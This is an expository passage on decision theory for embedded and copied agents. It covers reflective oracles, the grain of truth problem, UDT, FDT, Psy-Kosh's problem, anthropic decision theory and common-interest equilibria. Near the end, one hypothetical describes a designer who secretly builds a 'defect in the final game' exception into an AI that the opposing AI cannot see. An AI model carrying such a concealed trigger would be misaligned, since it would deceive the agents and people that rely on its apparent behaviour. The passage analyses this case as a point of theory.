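The grain of truth condition requires only that the true universe have some positive probability, but this can be hard to satisfy because the true universe contains Anna, whose actions depend on her beliefs. Suppose she lists the policies that Ben might have and works out her best policy against them. That policy may not be on Ben's list of what she might do. If he adds it, his beliefs change, and his best policy may change to one that is not on her list. If she then adds that one, her own best policy may change again. They need lists that already contain the best policies for agents who hold those same lists.

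An agent can consider a very large set of hypotheses and still leave out the true one. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent, considers every environment that a computer program can generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. But no program can compute AIXI's choices, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains a second AIXI.

One solution uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. Normally, answering questions about programs that consult an oracle requires a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it, in the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?"

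A program can ask the oracle about its own output without contradiction because the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the threshold *p* in the question. For example, a program might ask whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An answer that was always yes or always no would be false. The oracle instead answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and neither answer is wrong.

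Randomising plays a similar role in game theory, where some games have an equilibrium only if players can randomise. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) shows that a reflective oracle can be used to find Nash equilibria in any game written as a payoff table, and that the Nash equilibria of a specially built game give the oracle's answers to suitable finite sets of questions.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used these oracles to build a class of environments that contains the ideal Bayesian agents that reason about that class. Its solution is "purely theoretical", although programs can approximate it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) provides strategies that satisfy the condition in any computable game. A program can approach these strategies through successive guesses, but it may never be possible to tell how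 close a guess is. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know which game they are playing.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the construction from environments to universes. They also offer a second kind of oracle, which answers questions about the agent's overall predictions instead of single programs. This version requires all agents to have the same prior and limits how far ahead they can plan.

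Whichever type of oracle the agents use, they must all consult the same one. Its answers are consistent with each other before play begins, which solves part of the agents' problem of predicting one another. This is a large assumption for agents that are supposed to have no way of checking on each other. No real computer could run the ideal agents either, and a practical approximation would probably lack the grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the theory's benefit would survive in an approximation.

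### Whether simplicity favours similar agents

In the repeated game, Anna and Ben's cooperation depended on *α*, the probability Anna assigned before play to Ben being her copy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a high *α*. They use the Solomonoff prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A description of a universe with two copies includes only one policy and an instruction to use it twice, so it is about half as long as a description with two unrelated policies of similar complexity.

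This shows that a particular pair of copies gets more weight than a particular unrelated pair, but there are many more unrelated pairs. Suppose each policy takes 100 bits to describe and the instruction "use it again" takes 10. Each pair of copies then has a weight of 2⁻¹¹⁰, and each unrelated pair has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰ pairs of copies and 2²⁰⁰ unrelated pairs, so copies get only about a thousandth of the total weight of unrelated pairs, and *α* is about 0.001. If the instruction took one bit, *α* would be about a third. *α* therefore depends on the length of the instruction, which varies with the programming language, and not on how complex the policies are.

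A prior that favours simplicity helps more once Anna has seen Ben match her in a complicated pattern of behaviour, because an independent partner would have been very unlikely to produce it. Mutual defection is poor evidence by comparison, because "always defect" is one of the simplest policies. The prior therefore gives that policy relatively high weight, which raises the *α* that Anna needs before she will ever cooperate. "Do the opposite of Anna" is also a short instruction. If she has credence *d* in a partner who follows it, the link falls from *c* to *c* − *d* until a match rules out that partner.

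The theorem that Meulemans and colleagues prove is about dependence in general. Their measure of similarity between an agent's policy and its environment, which includes any other agents, is

log [ *w*(policy and environment together) / (*w*(policy) × *w*(environment)) ],

where *w* is the prior probability. This is roughly the number of bits one saves by describing the two together, or about 90 for the copies above. Under any Solomonoff prior, whatever the programming language, beliefs about oneself and one's environment are never fully independent, and some pairs have as high a similarity as one likes.

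The theorem shows that such pairs exist among the hypotheses. It gives Anna no information about Ben, and it does not imply that the link between them is above 1/2. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the measure counts any dependence, even between policies that work quite differently, and that a high value may leave an agent's predictions unchanged. They also show that an agent predicts at least as well on average with linked beliefs as with unlinked ones. But this average weights each universe by the agent's own prior, so an agent whose prior overstates similarity could still predict worse in the actual universe.

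### Beliefs that play never tests

Anna can also be wrong about similarity without ever making a wrong prediction. Suppose she starts with an *α* of 0.6, which leads her to cooperate from the first round, and Ben is an unrelated agent who always cooperates. Both then cooperate in every round. If a fifth of the policies in the pool always cooperate with a cooperator, her credence that Ben is a copy rises towards 0.88. She gets 2 per round but could have had 3 by defecting, because Ben would have cooperated anyway. The grain of truth condition holds, since her hypotheses include an independent partner who always cooperates. Her predictions of both players' actions become as accurate as the theorem guarantees, but her belief about what Ben would do if she defected remains false.

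The problem is worse when agents must also learn their payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. An agent may believe that any departure from its present policy would lead to disaster, so it never departs and never learns whether the belief is true. This can also happen to ordinary learners, but an embedded agent has an additional reason to expect disaster, because it may take the departure itself as a sign that it is in a bad universe.

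If Anna cared about later rounds, she could defect once as a test. A copy would run the same test in the same round and defect too, while a partner who always cooperates would still cooperate, so she could tell them apart. But if an agent is confident that a test would be disastrous, the expected benefit of learning from it is often too small to justify running it. Ordinary learners can explore more actively with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its credence in each, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. However, random exploration can do lasting damage, and Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting such methods to embedded agents for future work.

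## Choosing a policy instead of an act

Exact copies of an agent that have seen different things may act differently, and sometimes they need to. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an example in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010). Someone copies an agent, then tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Suppose each gets 10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

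Copy 1 might start by comparing its two acts. It knows that copy 2 would make the same choice if it had also heard "1", but copy 2 heard "2". If copy 1 thinks copy 2 is equally likely to take A or B regardless of what copy 1 does, both acts are worth 5. If it thinks copy 2 will match its choice, both are worth nothing. Either way, copy 1 has no reason to prefer one act over the other. The copies could each toss a coin, but they would then succeed only half the time, like the superrational players who had to choose different actions.

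They can do better by using their numbers. There are four possible policies:

| Policy followed by both copies | Each copy gets |
|---|---|
| 1 takes A, 2 takes A | 0 |
| 1 takes A, 2 takes B | 10 |
| 1 takes B, 2 takes A | 10 |
| 1 takes B, 2 takes B | 0 |

Two policies tie for best, so the copies must break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the first on the list. Since they run the same program, they will do this and succeed every time, as long as the tie-breaking rule does not depend on their numbers or on chance.

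Comparing acts can also fail when only one policy is best. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and lets the agent ask for $10 or $20. She also simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the agent thinks its simulated self will ask for $20 with probability *q*, whatever the agent itself asks for. Asking for $20 is worth 20*q* and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*), so the agent asks for $10 if *q* is below 1/3. The simulation reasons the same way and also asks for $10, which confirms the agent's low estimate. An agent that compared policies would see that asking for $20 however the coin lands is best.

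### Updateless decision theory

The 2010 example exposed a fault in updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai had proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In UDT, the agent is a program and the world is a larger program that runs it, perhaps in several places. The agent's input is everything it remembers and observes, and its output is what it does. The same program always gives the same output for the same input, so the agent's choice of output determines what happens everywhere the world runs the agent on that input.

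McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the original version, now called UDT1, formally. The agent starts with a list of programs that might describe the world, the ways each might run, and a utility *U*(*E*) for every combination *E* of these histories. It then does the following:

1. Receive an input *X*.
2. For each possible output *Y*, estimate the probability *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) of each combination of histories, supposing that the algorithm returns *Y* on input *X*.
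3. Calculate the expected utility of *Y*, which is the sum of *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*) over all *E*.
4. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, compares policies:

1. Set the input aside.
2. For each policy *f*, estimate the probability *M*(*f*, *E*) of each combination of histories, supposing that the algorithm follows *f*.
3. Calculate the expected utility of *f*, which is the sum of *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*) over all *E*.
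4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using a fixed rule to break ties.
5. Look at the input *X* and return *f*(*X*).

Copies with the same goals and prior beliefs choose the same policy in step 4, because nothing up to that point depends on what they have observed. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the agent's point of view as "You're all your copies at once." Updateless agents with different priors may choose different policies.

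In both versions, the agent keeps its original probabilities when it evaluates its options. Dai illustrates this with the counterfactual mugging problem. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent chooses whether to give up the $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $10,000, but only if a predictor expects that it would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. An updateless agent still gives tails a weight of one half. Paying costs it $50 on average and gains it $5,000 times the amount by which its choice to pay raises the probability that the predictor expects payment. It therefore pays if that increase is above 0.01. With a perfect predictor, agents who pay end up with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for those who refuse.

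An updateless agent still uses its observations to determine which part of its policy applies. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones, and must state the probability that the next ball is red. Under the policy with the best average score, the agent answers 4/9 after seeing one red ball, just as it would by ordinary updating.

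The drawback of UDT1.1 is the number of policies the agent must compare. Ten yes-or-no observations give 1,024 possible inputs. With two acts available for each input, the agent has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits.

### The "obey the instruction" game

Suppose Anna and Ben are copies in separate rooms, each with a button marked 1 and a button marked 2. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, each gets 500. If only one obeys, each gets 100. If neither obeys, they get nothing. If the experimenter picks each instruction by a separate coin toss, the four policies have these average payoffs:

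| Policy followed by both | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Obey | 500 |
| Always press 1 | 175 |
| Always press 2 | 175 |
| Press the other button | 0 |

UDT1.1 therefore selects "obey". UDT1 can fail here if the agent relies only on what it can prove. On hearing "1", Anna looks for a proof that she will get a particular payoff if every copy that hears "1" presses 1. But Ben may have heard "2", in which case the supposition doesn't determine what he does, so no particular payoff follows. UDT1 would work if neither of them received an instruction and both got 200 for pressing 2 and 100 for pressing 1, because the supposition would then cover both players.

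The game is a weaker argument for policies than Dai's example, because an agent that uses probabilities can solve it by comparing acts. Let *a* be the probability that Ben obeys if Anna does, and *b* the probability that he obeys if she doesn't. Obeying is worth 100 + 400*a*, which is at least 100, and disobeying is worth 100*b*, which is at most 100. Anna should therefore obey unless she is certain that Ben will do the opposite of what she does, in which case the two acts are equally good. In Dai's example, even reasonable probabilities can leave the copies without an answer. Groups whose members share a goal but have different information often face that harder kind of problem.

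### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed a closely related theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The agent chooses the output of that function that would have the best results.

Two working calculators both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither influences the other. If we imagine a different answer to the sum, we should imagine it on both screens. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence". It also holds between an agent and its twin, and between an agent and a predictor that accurately models how the agent decides.

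If Ben is Anna's twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they both compute the same function. Under FDT, she therefore compares only the outcomes in which they choose alike, and cooperates. The argument resembles Hofstadter's, but it requires only that Ben's choice depend on the same function as hers, not that the game be symmetric or that rational players must agree. It therefore also applies to Newcomb's problem, where the other party is a predictor.

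The three theories differ in what the agent supposes when it calculates the expected payoff of an act *a*:

| Theory | Expected payoff of *a* |
|---|---|
| EDT | E(payoff given the observations and act = *a*) |
| CDT | E(payoff given the observations and do(act = *a*)) |
| FDT | E(payoff given do(output of the function for these observations = *a*)) |

The term "do" comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting one variable to a chosen value and recalculating only what depends on it. In CDT, the variable is Anna's physical act, and Ben's act does not depend on it. In FDT, the variable is the function's output, and both acts depend on it.

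This formula changes the output for one set of observations at a time, so it has the same trouble as UDT1 with Dai's example. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, though the choice doesn't affect the problems they discuss.

FDT also differs from EDT because it ignores correlations that do not come from a shared computation. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case called XOR blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she will not. She receives the letter, and under EDT she pays, because paying then proves that the house has no termites. The tickle defence does not change this,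 since the letter links her payment to the termites however well she knows herself.

Under FDT she refuses, because her decision affects whether she receives the letter but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 1 percent, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average and people who would refuse lose $10,000. She would also refuse under EDT if she chose a policy before any letter arrived, because her policy is no evidence about termites. The case therefore does not show that evidential reasoning itself is at fault. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss the older example of a harmless habit that is a sign of disease, but they consider it confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

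### Six decision theories

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two choices that FDT combines. One is how to work out what would follow from a decision. An evidential agent conditions on it, a causal agent supposes a physical change to its own decision, and a functional agent supposes a change to the output of its algorithm everywhere. The other choice is whether to update. An updateful agent evaluates acts in the light of what it has observed, while an updateless agent evaluates whole policies by its original probabilities. This gives six theories:

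| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
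| Updateless functional (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the million is there. The predictor put it there only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that updates on seeing the million takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000, while an updateless agent takes only the million. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the updateless agent's policy earns $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for always taking both boxes.

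Updatelessness changes what a causal agent does in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but not in the twin dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's policy, so a different policy would cause a different prediction. In the twin dilemma, Anna's and Ben's policies match only because both come from the same source code. If Anna physically changed her policy, Ben's would stay the same, and defecting would still give her 1 more. Neither player observes anything before choosing, so choosing a policy also amounts to choosing an act. Anna cooperates only if she supposes a change in what the code does wherever it runs. In the difference game, a causal agent could accept a cooperative policy because the other agent received a reading that depended on that policy.

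A causal agent's choice also depends on when it can commit. If Anna could decide what the code does before someone copied it, her decision would cause both twins' choices, so she would choose cooperation. According to LessWrong, the same is true in counterfactual mugging, where a causal agent will commit to paying if it can do so before the predictor scans it. If it can commit only after the scan, it will refuse, even if nobody has yet seen how the coin landed.

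To solve Dai's example, an agent must choose a policy and recognize that its choice is linked to its copy's. An updateless causal agent compares policies but treats the other copy's policy as fixed, so it chooses "1 takes A, 2 takes B" only if it already expects the other copy to follow that policy. An updateful functional agent knows that its copy gives the same output for the same input, but the two copies receive different inputs, so this doesn't tell it what the other copy will do.

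Following the best policy can turn out very badly in the situation an agent actually faces. Suppose a blackmailer can do $1,000,000 of damage and demands $1,000 to prevent it, but threatens only people she expects to pay. If she wrongly threatens 0.09 percent of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An agent that follows FDT therefore refuses, and if she threatens it anyway, it loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls such advice "insane" in a case where the blackmailer wants only $1, because someone who has already received the threat can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. They disagree about whether to judge a decision rule by how it does in each situation or by how its followers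 do on average, including in situations they avoid because of it.

### Supposing that an algorithm does something else

If Anna's algorithm returns "cooperate" in the twin dilemma, that is a mathematical fact. To compare her options under FDT, she must also suppose that the same algorithm, with the same input, returns "defect". That output is as impossible as 6,288 and 1,048 adding up to 3,159. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, argues that nobody has a good account of how to suppose such a thing.

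In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If the algorithm does not return "defect", supposing that it does implies both that Ben defects and that he cooperates. Anna could try to block the unwanted conclusions by staying certain of basic arithmetic, but arithmetic rules out what she is supposing, so her probabilities would be incoherent. She must also decide what else would be different, such as the algorithm's outputs in other games. If those changed too, she might choose an act in this game because of the benefits of a different act in another.

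Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the main drawback of functional decision theory (FDT) compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks an account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, but they regard the problem as technical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as what a predictor would have expected. This reply is most convincing while an agent is still deliberating and does not know which supposition is impossible. It is less convincing for an agent that already knows what FDT recommends, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a competent FDT agent to be almost certain of this.

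Their formula avoids the difficulty by giving the agent a diagram of everything that depends on its output. For exact copies, the diagram is easy to draw. In less clear cases, drawing it requires already knowing how much the other agent's choice depends on one's own. MacDermott and colleagues call this an "epistemic problem". An evidential agent could learn what it needs by watching similar agents, and a causal agent could learn it from an experiment that assigned acts at random, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a functional agent would find out what depends on its algorithm.

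One way out is to suppose something possible instead, and Schwarz suggests "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act". But Anna would still have to decide whether being that kind of agent is evidence about Ben. She is reasoning evidentially if she revises her beliefs about him and causally if she holds them fixed. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It agrees with FDT on all three problems in the table and needs only correlations. Anna would then again have to estimate how strong the correlation is after accounting for what she knows about herself.

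### The "mathematical intuition" in UDT

UDT has a similar gap. The probabilities *M* come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a part of the program that forms beliefs about what would follow from each output. Dai assumed that the agent has one and did not specify how to build it. McAllister's formal version also assumes it.

If, according to *M*, a copy that hears "1" will probably take A and a copy that hears "2" will probably take B, then even UDT1 solves Dai's example, because each copy does best by taking the option predicted for it. But if, according to *M*, both copies will probably take A, both take B and get nothing. UDT1 succeeds in the first case only because of *M*, and it does not explain why an agent should have that *M* and not the other.

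UDT1.1 requires less of *M* in this example, because the payoff follows from the rules of the game once the agent supposes that both copies follow a given policy. But *M* must still identify the other agent as running the same algorithm. Anna relies on this in the Prisoner's Dilemma when she compares 2 with 1 and ignores the outcomes in which the players choose differently.

Defenders of UDT reply that any capable reasoner needs some way to handle uncertainty about mathematics, because no agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows. This is a fair reason to treat the gap as a problem for everyone, but it does not help Anna decide now, because UDT gives her a definite answer only when someone has specified how the other agent's choice depends on hers.

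### Which agents run the same procedure

Exact copies are the easiest case. Dai also includes programs that are written differently but always give the same outputs, and programs whose outputs match only for some inputs. For Yudkowsky and Soares, an imperfect model of an agent still depends on the agent's function, but more weakly. Suppose Ben's program runs Anna's and reverses the answer one time in ten. He then cooperates with probability 0.9 if her function returns "cooperate" and 0.1 if it returns "defect". The link between their choices is the difference, 0.8, and she should cooperate.

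Suppose someone wrote Ben's program independently, and it has given the same answer as Anna's in 90 percent of past games. If the two programs compute roughly the same function, the link may again be about 0.8. If they compute different functions that often happen to agree, Ben's output does not depend on Anna's, and she should defect. The record is not enough to tell which description is right. It is even harder to tell whether two people who merely share a temperament are running the same procedure.

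If Anna is an evidential agent, she does not have to say whether she and Ben share an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues point out that evidence about what one agent decides is also evidence about what similar agents decide, so Anna can treat similarity as a matter of degree.

Schwarz gives a case in which counting too many agents as the same leads to strange advice. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have children. Yet he already exists, and if he followed CDT he could stay childless without affecting his father's choice. A commenter on Schwarz's essay replies that sons who follow FDT are more likely to exist if following it means having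 children. Schwarz answers that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

Agents may also run different procedures because someone has added an exception to one of them. A comment below Dai's post describes two people who each design an AI. Each AI will face several problems alone and then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against the other, without seeing its code. Each designer receives whatever their AI scores. A designer who thinks it rational to defect in such a game has a reason to write an updateless program with one exception, "defect in the final game". The other AI cannot see the exception, so the designers face a Prisoner's Dilemma of their own. An AI without the exception will cooperate if it assumes its opponent also lacks it, and will get 0 if that assumption is wrong. Before relying on their shared algorithm, it would have to estimate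 how likely the other designer was to leave the exception out, given that its own designer did.

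## Same goals, different information

The two AI designers have a reason to add an exception only because each wants their own program to score highly. Agents who all want the same thing gain nothing by cheating each other, but they can still choose badly together if each knows something the others do not.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

Ten people, including Anna, want a charity to get as much money as possible. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of the ten, picked at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine of them do. The organiser tells each person only whether she is a decider, then asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". The donation depends on the coin and the answers:

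| | All deciders say "yea" | All deciders say "nay" | Deciders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (one decider) | $100 | $700 | Cannot happen |
| Tails (nine deciders) | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |

This version, from the LessWrong post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, simplifies a puzzle about drawing marbles from a bucket that a user called Psy-Kosh posed in *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* The marbles replaced an earlier story about copied minds, to show that the same difficulty arises with ordinary people.

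Before the toss, a plan to say "yea" is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550 on average, and a plan to say "nay" is worth $700. The group should therefore plan to say "nay".

Suppose Anna learns that she is a decider. She had a 90 percent chance of becoming one on tails and a 10 percent chance on heads, so she should now be 90 percent sure of tails. If she assumes the other deciders will answer as she does, "yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, which is more than $700. But if every decider reasons this way, the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

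Her 90 percent estimate is correct, because if all ten people guess how the coin landed from their own status, nine will be right either way. The mistake must be in how she uses the probability, and LessWrong users have explained it in several ways.

One explanation is that Anna has left out the cases in which she is not a decider. In those cases heads is 90 percent likely, and a shared plan to say "yea" is worth only $190 on average. Compared with "nay", the plan gains an average of $210 in the half of cases where she is a decider and loses an average of $510 in the other half.

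Another is that she takes credit for the whole donation, although on tails she shares the decision with eight others. If she counts only a ninth of the donation on tails, "yea" is worth $110 and "nay" is worth $140, the same ratio as 550 to 700. The sharing matters because nine people hear the encouraging news on tails and only one does on heads. If the organiser instead picked one decider at random and used only that person's answer, each of the ten would have a one in ten chance of being picked whichever way the coin landed, so someone who learned that her answer would count should still think heads and tails equally likely.

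A third explanation is that the group has learned nothing, because somebody was always certain to become a decider. A smaller example in the marble discussion shows how a member can learn something when the group does not. Two people draw one marble each. One marble is green, and a coin toss determines whether the other is green or red. Anyone who draws green should assign a probability of 2/3 to both being green, but anyone making a plan for "whoever draws green" should still use the original 1/2.

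All three explanations assume that the deciders' answers change together. Anna can also drop that assumption and keep her 90 percent. Her expected donation then depends on what the other deciders would say:

| Other deciders' answer | Anna says "yea" | Anna says "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yea" | $910 | $70 |
| "Nay" | $10 | $700 |

If she holds the others' answers fixed, she should compare two figures in the same row. She originally compared $910 in the top row with $700 in the bottom row.

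An evidential reasoner who is certain that all deciders will answer alike does regard those two figures as her options. If she also updates to 90 percent, she says "yea". Some people conclude that evidential agents should not update on such facts. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that a way of updating needs its own epistemic justification, and that fitting badly with EDT is no argument against it. On this view, the $150 lost by a policy of saying "yea" gives the ten people a good reason to want each other to follow some other decision rule, but it does not show that Anna's beliefs are wrong.

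### Anthropic decision theory

Philosophers call reasoning "anthropic" if it starts from the fact that one exists or occupies a particular position. Their standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

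Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that settling whether Sleeping Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 is not enough to determine what she should do. She must also decide whether to treat her choices on the two days as linked. An evidential agent who says 1/2 generally acts the same way as a causal agent who says 1/3. Armstrong therefore uses only the coin's original probability and asks what Beauty would want every waking version of herself to do.

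Suppose that each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon for £*x* that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If all the money goes to a cause she supports, she gains 1 − *x* twice on tails and loses *x* once on heads. Her average gain is 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares instead about the average wellbeing of her waking selves, the gain on tails counts only once, her average gain is 1/2 − *x*, and she should pay no more than 50p. The price depends on her goals, and she can work it out without deciding whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

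Armstrong extends this to agents who are not identical by defining a "linking" as a restriction on the decisions that two agents could jointly reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For two identical agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, because both would reason from it in the same way and so choose alike. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected payoff given that linking and the original probabilities. In Psy-Kosh's problem, it would adopt "all deciders answer alike", compare $550 with $700 and say "nay".

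Armstrong does not claim that this is the ideal decision theory. He grants that a causal decision theorist could object to treating the decisions as linked, but replies that any agent would want others, including its own future copies, to treat them that way. He also does not cover decisions that are only probably linked. Agents with different goals would first have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, but the deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem have nothing to divide, and they don't need to treat their decisions as linked.

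### Why the best joint policy is an equilibrium

In a common-interest game, where everyone gets the same payoff, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. If Anna could raise her expected payoff by changing only her own part of that policy, she would raise everyone's. The result would be a better joint policy than the best one, which is impossible.

The same proof works after Anna sees her private information. If another act were better given her observation and the others' policies, she could improve the joint policy by changing what it prescribes for that one observation. She can therefore update on everything she learns, hold the others' policies fixed as a causal decision theorist would, and still want to do her part. In Psy-Kosh's problem, she can be 90 percent sure of tails and still say "nay", because if the others say "nay", then "nay" is worth $700 and "yea" is worth $10.

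This means Anna doesn't need an evidential link to the others, and they needn't be copies of her. She has to expect them to do their parts, but they have as much reason to do so as she has. The proof doesn't work for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Anna gains 1 by defecting while Ben loses 2. It also requires the players to agree on the probabilities, since otherwise a change that looks better to one may look worse to another.

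Economists have known this result since at least the 1970s. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who developed team theory, the economics of groups that share a goal. The paper calls the result obvious, but it has useful consequences.

McLennan's *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (1998) applied the analysis of games with shared goals to voting. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority is more likely than any single voter to pick the better of two options. Most proofs assume that people vote sincerely, each backing the option her own information favours. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) showed that sincere voting may not be a Nash equilibrium, even if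 all voters want the same result.

For example, suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, both kinds of error are equally bad, and each of three jurors has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time. All three must vote "guilty" to convict, so a juror's vote matters only if the other two vote "guilty". If they vote sincerely, both of their clues then point to guilt. If her own clue points to innocence, the three clues together still make guilt 70 percent likely, so she should vote "guilty". McLennan's answer is that the best combination of voting policies is an equilibrium and does at least as well as sincere voting. So if sincere voters would decide better as a group than any one of them alone, strategic voters can too.

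Some defenders of updateless decision theory (UDT) have drawn a practical rule from the theorem, which is that an agent whose goals everyone shares should stick to the best joint policy whatever it observes. UDT requires an agent to know who else runs its algorithm, but this rule requires only that the others be reasonable and have no motive to cheat. It solves Psy-Kosh's problem and Dai's example of the two numbered copies, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone objected that Anna should not say "nay" on her own if the others have all settled on "yea". So the rule still depends on an assumption about the others, although the theorem gives her a reason to make it.

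### Several equilibria

The best joint policy is an equilibrium, but there can also be worse equilibria. "Everyone says yea" is one in Psy-Kosh's problem, since a lone "nay" would be worth $70 instead of $910. If the other deciders answer independently of each other, Anna does better with "nay" unless each of them has more than about a 71 percent chance of saying "yea". "Nay" is therefore a fairly safe choice here, but in other games an agent could do badly by following the best policy alone.

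Several policies may also tie for best. The copies in Dai's example could break the tie because they ran the same program, but the two friends who each pick a station don't share a program, and the theorem does not help them choose.

Identical agents may be unable to follow the best joint policy if it gives them different roles. Emmons and colleagues describe two driverless taxis that can serve either a group of passengers who want to go home or a group who want to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If nothing distinguishes the taxis, both must use the same policy, and the best one is for each to choose a group by tossing a coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5.

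This is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither taxi can improve on 1.5 while the other tosses a coin. Emmons and colleagues prove that a shared policy in a common-interest game is always a Nash equilibrium if no small shared change would improve it. If one player could gain by switching to some action, everyone in her position could shift a tiny amount of probability to that action. This would be far more likely to change exactly one player's action than to change two or more, so the shift would help the group. In common-interest games, Hofstadter's superrational answer is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, although it is not one in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

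If the payoffs are only nearly equal, the result holds approximately. But a policy can be poor even if no small change improves it. "Everyone says yea" is such a policy. If all ten people became 1 percent less likely to say "yea", the average donation would fall by about $40. A learning process that started near this policy would probably stay there.

The taxis' coin tosses are also unstable if both taxis change at once. If one picks the home group with probability 0.6, the other does better by always going to work. Even if the second taxi shifts only slightly towards work, picking the home group with probability 0.4, the average rises to 1.52. If both pick the home group with probability 0.6, the average falls to 1.48. Two operators who each tried to improve their own taxi could therefore raise or lower the average.

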